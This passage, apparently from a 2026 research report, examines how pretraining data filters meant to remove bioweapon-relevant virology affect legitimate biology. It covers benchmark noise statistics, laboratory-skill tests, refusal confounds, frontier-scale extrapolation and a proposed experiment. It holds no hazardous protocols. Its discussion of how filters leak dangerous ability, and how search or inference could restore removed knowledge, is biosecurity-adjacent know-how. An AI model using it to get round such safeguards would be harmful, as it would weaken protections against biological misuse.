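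A developer could make a first estimate of how much legitimate virology knowledge filtering removes without a new training run. It could ask working virologists, before they see any results, which WMDP-Bio questions a graduate student in their field should be able to answer, then compare the filtered model's score on those questions with the baseline's. Even comparing scores within the benchmark's existing categories would help. With 228 questions on viral vectors, the choice of questions gives each model's score a standard error of about three points, so a loss of ten points or more would probably be visible.

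Li and colleagues have already weighed the two sides in this way for chemical threats. They wrote 408 questions on the subject but did not try to remove that knowledge from any model, because they were unsure that the added safety would outweigh the damage to general abilities.

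## Measuring expert biology beyond multiple-choice questions

Sorting WMDP-Bio's questions by who needs the answers would show how much publishable virology a filter removes, but not whether the filtered model can still help with an experiment. A biologist who asks an assistant why her cells keep dying can't give it four answers to choose from, and the cause may be a reagent she added three steps earlier. The exams in the filtering experiments include very little of this kind of troubleshooting, and they have too few questions to detect a modest loss even in the knowledge they cover.

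### What an exam leaves out

Multiple-choice questions mostly test whether a model recognises a fact. A model assisting an expert also has to recall facts without answer options, combine them, find faults in protocols, judge whether data support a conclusion, and keep a plan consistent through hours of work with software.

A filtered model can get worse at all of this while its exam score hardly moves. School and college exams mostly ask about the widely repeated facts that survive filtering. Small losses also compound over a long task. Suppose a task takes ten correct steps, and the unfiltered baseline gets each one right 95% of the time and the filtered model 90%:

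0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60  and  0.90¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

The filtered model finishes 35% of the tasks instead of 60%. On a 150-question exam with one such step per question, it would score about five percentage points lower, a gap usually too small to distinguish from chance by comparing the two totals. The true drop in task completion should be smaller, because real steps aren't independent and a scientist would catch some of the errors.

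Even unfiltered models often fail at this kind of work. In *BenchBench-Cloning*, Sivakumar, Ciaccia and colleagues (2026) asked eight AI systems to plan how to build plasmids (small circular DNA molecules), a routine job in molecular biology. One task required five plasmids. The first four were correct in 38 of the 39 submitted plans, but every plan omitted the fifth, a control needed to rule out another explanation. An exam can test individual DNA edits but can hardly test whether a model notices a missing control.

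Nobody knows how filtering affects this sort of ability. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists as an open question whether filtering one domain substantially changes a model's capabilities in another.

### 150 questions at 60 per cent

MMLU has 310 questions on high-school biology, 144 on college biology, 100 on medical genetics and 166 on virology. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the choice of questions alone gives its score a standard error of

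SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

On a 150-question exam, a score of 60% has a standard error of 4 percentage points. The difference between two independent scores has a standard error √2 times as large, or 5.7 points. To be significant at the usual 5% level, the difference must be at least 1.96 times that, or about 11 points. A filter could therefore reduce a model's correct answers by a sixth, from 60% to 50%, without producing a significant result.

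MMLU's virology exam has only 166 questions, and many of them contain errors. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) found errors in 57 of the 100 questions it checked. In about a third of the sample, the answer marked as correct was wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 60% on the whole exam and 91% on the questions without errors. If the sample is typical, only about 71 of the 166 questions are sound, and a ten-point drop in accuracy on those would lower the total score by about four points.

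Developers can do better by comparing the models question by question. Questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, don't affect the difference. If the baseline alone is right on b questions and the filtered model alone is right on c, then

difference = (b − c) / n  and  SE = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

Suppose the baseline model answers 90 of 150 questions correctly and the filtered model answers 81. Of these, 12 were answered correctly only by the baseline and 3 only by the filtered model. The gap is 6 points, but it would have to be about 11 to be significant if the two scores were independent. Because both models answered the same questions, we can use the paired standard error, which is 2.5 points and makes the 6-point gap significant.

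Two separately trained models may disagree more often than this. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) found that on many benchmarks a paired difference is about as noisy as a single score, which here would mean a detectable gap of about 8 points. Having each model answer every question many times reduces the noise further by averaging out random variation between answers. Wang's example is HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, nearly the same number of items as MMLU's virology exam. At 50% accuracy, the smallest detectable gap falls from 11 points to 8 with pairing, and to between 2 and 4 with both pairing and averaging.

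Repeated answers to one question, or answers to several questions about one scenario, are not independent evidence. *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for comparing models, notes that standard errors that account for this grouping can be more than three times as large as those that treat every answer as independent.

### Tests closer to laboratory work

LAB-Bench, a set of biology research tasks from 2024, covers finding and reading papers, interpreting figures, repairing protocols and working with DNA sequences. It is multiple-choice, and the best models scored close to the maximum on parts of it. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) is a successor with 1,912 tasks, most of which need a written answer. Models scored 26 to 46 points lower on it than on the matching parts of the original. Only 125 tasks involve finding the error in a protocol, and only 14 need a complete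 cloning plan, so a developer interested in one of these skills has few tasks to test it with. The team reports no human baseline.

OpenAI has an expert baseline for its open-answer version of ProtocolQA, the protocol questions from the original LAB-Bench. Wallace and colleagues report that the 80th-percentile expert scores 54% on it.

*BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) is the most promising test for measuring a filter's effect. Its 149 tasks are based on the changes scientists made when they adapted published protocols for their own experiments. A language model grades each answer against a weighted list of points and can give partial credit. Even with internet search, the highest-scoring model, Claude Opus 5, scored 59.2%, and the other eight scored between 34.1% and 47.1%.

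These figures are almost the same as the 150 questions and 60% in the earlier calculation, but the 95% margin of error is about 2.4 points instead of 8. The margin is smaller because partial credit varies less from task to task than all-or-nothing marks do, and because the team averaged ten attempts at each task. A test like this could detect losses that an exam of the same size would miss.

SecureBio's Molecular Biology Capabilities Test and Human Pathogen Capabilities Test are multiple-choice but harder to guess. Each question lists four to ten statements, and a model gets credit only for choosing all the true ones and no false ones. A question with six statements has 63 possible selections. A third SecureBio test, World-Class Biology, has 96 open questions about knowledge that only a handful of specialists have.

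Agent tasks come closest to long stretches of real work, because the model writes code, runs it and corrects its mistakes. BixBench gives an agent a research question and the data to answer it with. Some of its tasks require the agent to reproduce a published analysis and others require a new one, according to the *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* (2026). *CytoCoScientist* (2026) lists newer tests, including GeneBench-Pro, which checks whether an agent revises its hypothesis when the data justify it, and SpatialBench-Long, which requires an agent to draw conclusions from complex measurements of tissue. In SecureBio's ReproBAIT, an agent rebuilds a published biological AI tool from the paper that describes it. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from June 2026, recovered 82% of the original tools' performance on average, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

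*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents and human experts the same tasks. One was to write a program that makes a laboratory robot join pieces of DNA. The experts, who had up to five hours and no AI assistance, averaged 20% on this task, partly because it requires programming as well as biology. Two models scored 100% in every run. The researchers also ran scripts written by an older model on a real robot, and all three attempts produced the right DNA.

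The table gives the best score on each test from the 2026 reports cited here. The figures for SecureBio's three tests come from its own reports and the *Beam Model Technical Report*.

| Test | Size | Experts | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 200 questions | Median below 33% | About 60% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 100 questions | Median below 31% | 65% (GPT-5.5, pre-release) |
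| World-Class Biology | 96 questions | Mean below 14% | 68% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| BenchBench-Protocol | 149 tasks | Not measured | 59% (Claude Opus 5) |
| BenchBench-Cloning | 65 tasks | Not measured | 31% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| ABC-Bench, robot task | Up to 10 variants | Mean 20% | 100% (two models) |

The table's pathogen test results leave out two models that refused large parts of the test. The experts in SecureBio's tests mostly answered questions chosen to match their specialities, so the gap between them and the models is, if anything, understated.

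None of the experiments that compared matched filtered and unfiltered language models used any of these tests. The models in those experiments would have scored too low on most of the tests to show a difference. Gpt-oss-120b, which had filtered training data, is strong enough. It was one of 13 open-weight models in the Beam comparison, all of which scored at least 43% on molecular biology and 48% on human pathogens. A model with filtered training data can therefore beat the typical expert on both, though gpt-oss has no unfiltered baseline to compare it with.

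A test can also be too easy. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* observes that models quickly reached top scores on the publicly described biology benchmarks, including those meant to capture practical laboratory skill. If both models score 100% on the robot task, a real loss could go undetected. The two BenchBench tests leave the most room to detect a difference.

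### Refusals, later training and search

A model that refuses a question scores zero on it, even if it could have answered correctly. Wallace and colleagues report that the released gpt-oss models scored about 0% on a test where experts score about 20%, because the models refused every question. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions on the pathogen test, and GPT-5.4 refused 35%.

Evaluators often correct for this by counting only the questions that the model answered:

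corrected score = correct answers / (questions − refusals)

Scoring only the questions a model answers helps when refusals are rare. Beam refused 4.9% of World-Class Biology, and this correction raises its score from 37.9% to 39.8%. When a model refuses many questions, the corrected score covers a different and possibly easier set of questions. If a model refuses 35% of the questions and gets 70% of the rest right, its accuracy on the whole test could be anything from 46% to 81%. Refusals can also be partial. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 sometimes declined a task and then gave much of the answer anyway.

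The better solution is to test a version of each model that was not trained to refuse. SecureBio had access to such a version of GPT-5.6 Sol. This matters even more when comparing a filtered model with its baseline, because filtering can change what a model recognises as dangerous and therefore what it refuses. Invalid formatting can also lower scores. In BenchBench-Protocol, 12.1% of GLM 5.2's answers were in an invalid format and scored zero. If those answers had been as good as its others, its score would have been about 42% instead of 37%.

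A base model can't do most of these tasks, so some post-training is unavoidable, and it may repair or hide part of the damage from filtering, as it may have done for gpt-oss. If post-training repairs the damage, biologists lose nothing, but a developer who wants to know what the filter did also has to measure the damage before post-training.

Repeated attempts can help distinguish weak knowledge from missing knowledge. On the protocol-planning part of BenchBench-Cloning, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 27% of its attempts but solved 72% of the tasks at least once in ten tries. If filtering only makes a model less reliable, the gap to the baseline should narrow with more attempts, which should help much less if filtering removes a necessary fact.

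Search tools can supply missing facts, as the abstracts did in O'Brien and colleagues' open-book test. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) includes results on LAB-Bench questions that each depend on one particular paper. Models scored much higher on these questions when they had a tool that could search a library containing all those papers. This was the only LAB-Bench task in the report on which any model matched the experts.

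Search helps less with other work. Laurent and colleagues found that tools helped models find papers, but models still had trouble getting information out of figures, supplementary files and specialist databases. A scientist also has to know that something is missing before looking it up. In the cloning task with the missing control, several systems' answers mentioned the problem the control would have addressed but left out the control.

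### A test of the cost to a working biologist

The design below would measure how much a filter reduces the finished assistant's usefulness to a biologist. It borrows from *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which combines paired comparisons with a null test, where no true difference exists. That paper follows earlier work that also used known positive controls and equivalence bounds fixed in advance.

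1. **Models.** The developer pretrains a filtered model and two unfiltered baselines that differ only in their random seed. The gap between the two baselines gives a first idea of how far scores move when nobody has filtered anything. An altered copy of one baseline, with its virology removed by unlearning, serves as the positive control. If the test can't detect that loss, it is too weak to clear a filter.
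2. **Post-training.** All the models get the same post-training, with material from the forget domain taken out and no training to refuse. The developer also measures each model's loss on specialist papers before this stage, to record the original gap.
3. **Tasks.** Working biologists contribute 450 tasks from their own projects, 150 each from general molecular biology, immunology and ordinary virology, including vaccine and gene-therapy work. They cover protocol repair, experimental planning and the interpretation of data. Biosecurity reviewers remove anything hazardous before the models see it.
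4. **Tools.** Each model attempts every task ten times without tools and ten times with search and code. The search tool blocks pages that contain the answers.
5. **Grading.** Biologists who don't know which model wrote an answer grade one attempt per task under each condition. A language model grades the rest, and the developer checks it against the experts.
6. **Margin.** Before anyone sees a score, the developer and a panel of biologists agree on the largest loss they would accept in each field.

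At the price assumed earlier for gpt-oss-20b, the three pretraining runs would cost about $1.6 million. Experts would grade 1,800 answers from the filtered model and one baseline, which would take 450 hours at 15 minutes each. Liu and colleagues collected 175 hours of expert work for ABC-Bench, so this would be a large but not unreasonable effort.

The experts are worth their cost because automated graders disagree by more than a filter might change a model's score. When Sivakumar and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 regrade 20 of their protocol tasks, scores rose by 5.7 points on average, and by 10.6 points for its own answers. Much of this bias should cancel out when comparing two models that write alike, but only human grading can confirm this.

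Five points would be a reasonable equivalence margin. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about nine points higher than GPT-5.5 on World-Class Biology, so a five-point loss would undo a little more than half of that gain. If the tasks behave like those in BenchBench-Protocol, the difference between two models' scores in one field would have a standard error of roughly 1.2 to 1.7 points. An equivalence test could then rule out a five-point loss if the measured loss were below about two to three points. If each model answered each question once and answers were graded right or wrong, the developer would need about 1,000 questions per field, by Wang's rule of thumb for paired noise, to have a 90% chance of showing equivalence when the filter causes no loss.

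Comparing the two conditions would show what kind of loss a filter causes.

| Without tools | With tools | What the biologist loses |
|---|---|---|
| Within the margin | Within the margin | Less than five points on work of this kind |
| Larger loss | Within the margin | Facts that a search can replace, at some cost in time |
| Larger loss | Larger loss | Understanding that the available papers don't restore |
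| Within the margin | Larger loss | The ability to use what a search finds |

The developer should publish the results for each field separately, so that the average doesn't hide a loss confined to virology. If it can't tell from the data whether a loss exceeds the margin, it should report the range of losses that remain possible.

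## Whether the small costs persist in frontier models

Developers who want to filter the training data of a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, have only results from much smaller models to go by. Those results suggest that general ability will be largely unaffected. Ability in specialist biology is likely to suffer more, mainly because keeping a large model below a fixed level of dangerous ability will probably require removing more biology from its training data than the small experiments did.

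### How far the experiments are from the frontier

A standard estimate of the arithmetic needed to train a model is

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Each model that O'Brien and colleagues trained took about 6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (5.5 × 10¹¹) operations, or about 2.3 × 10²². The largest models in the GRAM experiments, with 5 billion parameters, took about 3 × 10²¹.

OpenAI gave no exact token count for gpt-oss-120b, so this estimate of its training compute uses chip-hours instead. The Deep Ignorance runs took about 15,600 chip-hours each, which works out to 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per chip per second. If OpenAI's chips ran at the same rate, their 2.1 million chip-hours come to about 3 × 10²⁴ operations.

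Epoch AI, which keeps a database of training runs, estimates that the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Many leading models use less. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) relays a statement from Anthropic that most of its frontier models used no more than 10²⁶ operations, including post-training. A reply to the post points out that the statement covers only most of the Claude models released in 2026, so the strongest may have used more.

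| Filtered model | Compute | Matched baseline | A 10²⁶ run uses | Grok 4 used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest in the GRAM experiments | 3 × 10²¹ | Yes | 33,000 times as much | 170,000 times as much |
| Deep Ignorance | 2.3 × 10²² | Yes | 4,400 times | 22,000 times |
| gpt-oss-120b | About 3 × 10²⁴ | No | 33 times | 170 times |

Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, compute would take a little over six years to grow from the amount used in Deep Ignorance to the amount used for Grok 4.

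The best evidence on how filtering's effect on legitimate biology changes with model size comes from Roland and colleagues, who tested seven model sizes spanning a factor of about 10,000 in compute. Frontier models use 33,000 to 170,000 times as much compute as the largest of these, so applying the results to them means extrapolating over a wider range than the one measured. Roland and colleagues write that they have not verified whether their trends continue at frontier scale.

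### What the flat trend leaves out

In those experiments, filtering barely reduced performance on core text or the retained domain at any model size. This is a good reason to expect a filtered frontier model to write code and discuss history about as well as an unfiltered one. It is a weaker reason to expect the two to perform equally well in immunology, partly because nobody tested immunology separately.

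Roland and colleagues labelled text by its source, so their filter made almost no mistakes. Filters used in practice wrongly remove some ordinary biology, and the study's results can't show whether those mistakes become more harmful as models grow.

They also kept virology at 0.25% of the training text throughout, so the amount of virology text grew with the model, from about 2.4 million tokens to 250 million. Frontier developers can't continue that pattern. In a corpus of 20 trillion tokens, 0.25% would be 50 billion tokens, or five million papers of 10,000 tokens each, which is probably more than virologists have ever published. Developers run out of new specialist text long before they run out of new web pages, and none of the scaling experiments with language models reproduced that shortage.

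### Keeping a larger model below a fixed limit

In the published token-filtering, GRAM and protein experiments, filters became more effective as models grew, when each filtered model was compared with an unfiltered one of the same size. But a developer worried about misuse wants to keep a model below a fixed level of ability, whatever an unfiltered model could do. In all three experiments, larger filtered models were still better at the removed subject than smaller ones, so a filter that keeps a small model below that level may not do so for a large one.

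The compute ratio gives a rough idea of how strong the filter has to be:

highest acceptable ratio = compute of an unfiltered model at the limit / compute of the filtered model

OpenAI judged that gpt-oss-120b stayed below its "High" capability level even after adversarial fine-tuning. If a developer takes that model's 3 × 10²⁴ training operations as the limit, a filtered model trained with as much compute as Grok 4 would need a ratio of 1/170 or lower on the dangerous subject. A model trained with ten times Grok 4's compute would need a ratio of 1/1,700 or lower.

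In the largest models that Rathi and Radford trained, removing medical documents cut effective compute for medicine to about 1/30, and removing medical tokens cut it to about 1/7,000. The document filter would therefore be too weak for a model of Grok 4's size, and the token filter would be strong enough. This comparison is crude because medicine is an easier target than threat-related virology, the ratios became more extreme with model size, and gpt-oss owes much of its ability to post-training and was itself filtered. Still, the limit stays fixed as models use more compute, so the filter has to get stronger. Stronger filters have so far done more damage to related subjects, as in Glarou and Jaggi's comparison of the two medical filters.

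### What a filter leaves behind

A larger corpus also contains more of the hazardous text that a filter misses. Suppose a filter has a recall of 95%, and the corpus grows from 550 billion tokens to 20 trillion with the same share of hazardous text. The amount left behind grows 36-fold. To keep it constant, recall would have to rise to

1 − 0.05 × (0.55 / 20) ≈ 99.86%

In the earlier example of 1,000 documents, the filter with 95% recall removed 5% of the harmless ones. If the classifier's scores for hazardous and harmless documents follow two bell curves of equal width, raising its recall to 99.86% would remove about 38% of the harmless documents. That is close to a worst case, because much hazardous text comes from scientific papers, whose number doesn't grow with the size of a crawl, and because a better classifier would remove fewer harmless documents at the same recall.

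Larger models may also learn more from each document that the filter misses. In their 2026 review of open-weight safeguards, Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, which need fewer examples to learn something, require increasingly extensive filtering.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the small costs might persist in frontier models. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, studied filters for text quality, not safety. In one experiment, they added other web documents, with the words in random order, to 670 million tokens of unfiltered web text. The scrambled text made a model with 15 million parameters worse. A model with 330 million parameters, trained for long enough, did better with the scrambled text than without it, except in the most diluted mixture, where the added text was eight times the size of the original. The likely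 reason is that scrambled documents still show which words belong together, and only the larger model could use that information. Frontier models might therefore lose something when a filter removes text that small models can't learn from.

Rathi and Radford's results suggest the opposite, at least up to 1.8 billion parameters. Their imperfect token classifier must have let through a good deal of medical text. If larger models had made up for the filter by learning more from that text, the filtered models should have caught up with the baseline as they grew, but they fell further behind. Nobody has published the same comparison for threat-related biology, or varied a filter's recall across several model sizes, which would test the argument directly.

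### When removed papers can't be replaced

Roland and colleagues think small models improve at specialist text mostly by getting better at language in general. That would also explain why filters become more effective as models get larger. A larger model has already learned most of what general text can teach it about a virology paper, so more of its further improvement has to come from virology papers themselves.

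They offer this as speculation about the removed subject, but if it is correct, it should apply equally to papers that a filter removes by mistake. A small model that never sees half of the immunology literature may lose little, because it would have learned little from those papers anyway. A frontier model would have learned much more. The limited evidence on adjacent subjects shows no clear trend. In Glarou and Jaggi's models, the damage from document filtering to school and college biology neither shrank nor clearly grew with model size. The test questions were also too basic to show what happens to research knowledge.

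The usual remedy is to replace the removed text with something similar, which is harder for frontier models. Mohri and colleagues compared an unfiltered pool of web text with five filtered versions, which kept between 2.1% and 50.4% of it. Small models did better on filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters did better on the unfiltered pool if they were trained long enough, because the filtered versions ran out of new text sooner. The team predicts, based on larger versions of the experiment, that a whole web crawl of 240 trillion tokens could become better than a filtered one at around 10³⁰ operations, about 2,000 times as many as Grok 4 used.

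This result is relevant to fields where good text is already scarce, but it does not imply that biological filters will damage general ability. Quality filters discard half of the text or more, while the biological filters in the Deep Ignorance experiment discarded between 1% and 8% of pretraining documents. Mohri and colleagues cite earlier work showing that repeating data brings diminishing returns after about four passes. The Deep Ignorance models went only slightly beyond one pass, so repeated pages were nearly as useful to them as new ones. A frontier developer may already train its model on the best biology papers several times. If a filter then removes a tenth of those papers, another pass over the rest would replace the lost tokens but very little of the lost content.

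The loss would matter most in expert work, but small models have little expert ability to lose, so testing them can miss the loss. In the protein experiments, testing only the smaller models would have suggested that vaccine researchers lose nothing.

### A bigger budget for the classifier

The strongest reason to expect the cost to shrink is that developers of large models can afford much better filters. Training on a token takes about three times as much compute per parameter as scoring it, so if a developer spends a fraction f of its training compute on scoring the whole corpus once, the largest classifier it can afford has

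classifier parameters = 3 × f × model parameters

With f at 1%, a developer training a model like Deep Ignorance could run a classifier with about 200 million parameters. For a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, the same 1% allows a classifier with 3 billion. If a blocklist clears 90% of the documents first, the classifier can be ten times larger, at 30 billion. A classifier of that size could follow an argument across a whole paper, whereas a small one mostly responds to vocabulary. It would probably keep both the basketball tournament document and the lung transplant study that the Deep Ignorance filter removed.

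O'Brien and colleagues expect this kind of improvement, and their shorter account of the experiment predicts that better filters will preserve even more ability "while removing far less data". That seems right for documents removed by mistake. The only published warning is from Chen and colleagues, who found that their most accurate classifier on synthetic documents contributed to their least effective filter. A developer would therefore still have to check the classifier on real text.

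However, a better classifier only helps a developer remove the biology it has decided to remove. If keeping a frontier model below the limit requires removing general virology, virologists will lose the model's help with it even if the classifier is excellent. Anthropic warned of this entanglement between dangerous and legitimate biology, which limits removable modules as well as filters.

### Working around the gaps

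Larger models might also reconstruct missing knowledge from the text that remains. A model trained on plenty of cell biology and immunology could infer a fact about a virus that no remaining document states. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which language models inferred general facts from scattered evidence in their training data, and they ask whether dangerous abilities could emerge from text that passes the filter.

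If models could fill the gaps that a filter leaves, those gaps would matter less to biologists. The scaling experiments give little sign of this so far. If models were filling the gaps, the compute ratio on removed subjects should rise with model size, but it fell. However, those experiments measured how well models predict text, and a model may be able to use long reasoning to reach an answer that it would not predict in a single step.

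Search tools are a more dependable substitute. They already make up for missing facts in small filtered models when the question is simple, and frontier models use them far more skilfully. But search tools can't easily supply the judgement to know what to look for. Casper and colleagues note that human experts search their own field better than outsiders do, and expect that the same may hold for models, though they know of no direct test in large models. If it does hold, a virologist using a filtered assistant with a search tool would get correct facts but worse choices about which facts matter.

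Both of these developments also weaken the filter's protection. A model that can infer or look up what the filter removed is more useful to attackers as well as to vaccine laboratories, so the loss to biology shrinks only because the filter withholds less. A company that controls the search tool can partly avoid this by blocking hazardous pages for ordinary users, but a developer of open-weight models cannot. Of the three developments, only better classifiers could reduce the loss to biology without weakening the protection.

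### What an Anthropic employee reported

In a 2026 public post, Jerry Wei, who works on misuse safeguards at Anthropic, explained why the company decided against relying on data filtering for chemical and biological weapons. Wei wrote that filtering out only very specific information had relatively small effects on the models' abilities in those areas, and that broader filtering had mixed results. More research might have helped, but making the models truly unhelpful to an attacker would probably have meant removing a very broad range of biology and chemistry, which would have made them much less useful in science. Wei also expected filtering to become less effective as models do more of their own research with tools. Anthropic had tried filtering the data that teaches this skill too, but did not find that it gave enough assurance.

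This is the closest thing to public evidence from a frontier developer, and it supports the view that the loss in legitimate biology grows. But Wei gave no model sizes, scores or removal rates, and the statement about broad filtering is a prediction about what would have been needed, not a measurement.

Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood Research scientist who had commented on gpt-oss, brought the post to a forum, where Kyle O'Brien replied in a personal capacity. O'Brien welcomed the account but wanted more evidence before anyone changed their mind in either direction, and asked:

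- how much adjacent knowledge the models lost for a given fall in dangerous ability, compared with an unfiltered baseline
- whether the filter was a simple blocklist or a pipeline with several stages
- whether Anthropic had replaced the removed documents with harmless ones on related subjects, or trained the models further on safe data to repair any damage
- whether the tests were like textbook exams or were expert-written tasks for agents
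- whether Anthropic had run these experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones

The question about replacements arises from the Deep Ignorance work, where O'Brien wrote that replacing the flagged documents with extra general biology had prevented most of the damage to harmless knowledge. It is especially important to know whether Anthropic did the same, because filtering without replacements would look more damaging than it needs to be.

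Another participant in the discussion gave a second-hand account that would explain Wei's conclusion. According to this person, Anthropic filtered some CBRN data for Claude Opus 4, hoping to keep the model below the capability threshold at which its policy requires stronger safeguards, but could not show that this had worked. The threshold is defined by whether a model can help people with only a basic scientific education, which is a low threshold for a frontier model that can search the web.

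Some participants wondered what had changed since August 2025, when Chen and colleagues published an encouraging result. Possibly nothing had changed. The result was a drop of 2.9 points on threat questions with no visible harm to other abilities. It is fair for a researcher to call that a promising trade-off and for someone who must keep a product below a fixed limit to call it a small effect.

Wei and O'Brien also disagree less than they seem to. O'Brien expects that a narrow set of abilities will be hard to remove with simple filters, and suggests that a developer could give most people a filtered model and give registered biologists a version trained further on the removed material. O'Brien guesses that the filtered model might be useful up to roughly the knowledge of a first-year doctoral student. If so, specialists would have to register or accept a real loss of usefulness. Wei and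 O'Brien disagree mainly about how many people this would affect and whether the extra safety is worth it.

### What developers have disclosed

Outsiders can't easily check either view against released models. In *2025 in Review*, SecureBio's directors, Mueller and Donoughe (2026), report that the organisation gave developers training datasets and lists of dangerous biological topics for pretraining filters, and that these contributed directly to the design of several frontier models. This suggests that filtering is more common in frontier models than the few detailed accounts imply. Mueller and Donoughe also write that the work reduces dangerous abilities while preserving beneficial ones, but they name no models and give no measurements.

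Stella Biderman, who leads EleutherAI, told Fortune (2025) that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic certainly could filter their data in this way, but that they are too secretive for outsiders to know whether they do. Biderman attributed the secrecy to competition and worries about copyright. Casper and colleagues similarly complain that the documents published with new models often omit how much data the developer filtered or how much compute the filtering took.

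From the existing studies, Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering can build lasting safeguards when it covers an entire scientific domain, but not when it covers only a niche topic. This agrees with Wei's experience of narrow filters, and it is bad for legitimate biology because a domain-wide filter removes much more of what researchers need. The evidence for this conclusion is thin, however. Casper and colleagues count gpt-oss as a case in which filtering was ineffective, but OpenAI never trained an unfiltered version for comparison, so its results can't show that.

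### Results that would settle it

The two views imply different results for an experiment that nobody has yet published. A developer would train filtered and unfiltered models at several sizes, adjusting the filter at each size to keep dangerous ability at the same level.

| Measurement | If the cost grows | If the cost stays small or shrinks |
|---|---|---|
| Share of biology text the filter must remove | Rises with model size | Stays level, or falls as classifiers improve |
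| Compute ratio on immunology and molecular biology papers | Falls with model size | Stays near 1 |
| Expert laboratory tasks, with search tools | Filtered model stays behind | Filtered model catches up |
| Effect of adding replacement biology text | Fades once the developer has used the good papers several times | Continues to repair most of the damage |

A comparison across model sizes has to hold dangerous ability constant. If the developer used the same filter at every size, the loss in legitimate biology ability could stay flat because the filter was no longer strong enough to keep the larger models' dangerous ability below the limit.

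Mixed results are quite possible. Better classifiers might remove less material by mistake while the range of subjects that must be filtered out keeps widening. In that case, a newer filter would be better for plant biologists and worse for virologists.

The experiment could use three model sizes, trained with 10²², 10²³ and 10²⁴ operations, which would extend the evidence to more than 40 times the compute of Deep Ignorance without requiring a frontier model. At the chip speed estimated above and the assumed price of $2.50 per chip-hour, a run of 10²⁴ operations would cost about $1.7 million. Training an unfiltered baseline and two filtered models at each size would cost about $5.8 million, plus the cost of runs to tune the filters, most of which the developer could do at the smaller sizes. A frontier company could easily afford this, but it is a lot of money for a non-profit. O'Brien wrote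 that EleutherAI and Geodesic Research, another research group, wanted to study how filtering scales but lacked the compute, and hoped to begin in 2026, perhaps not until the second half of the year.
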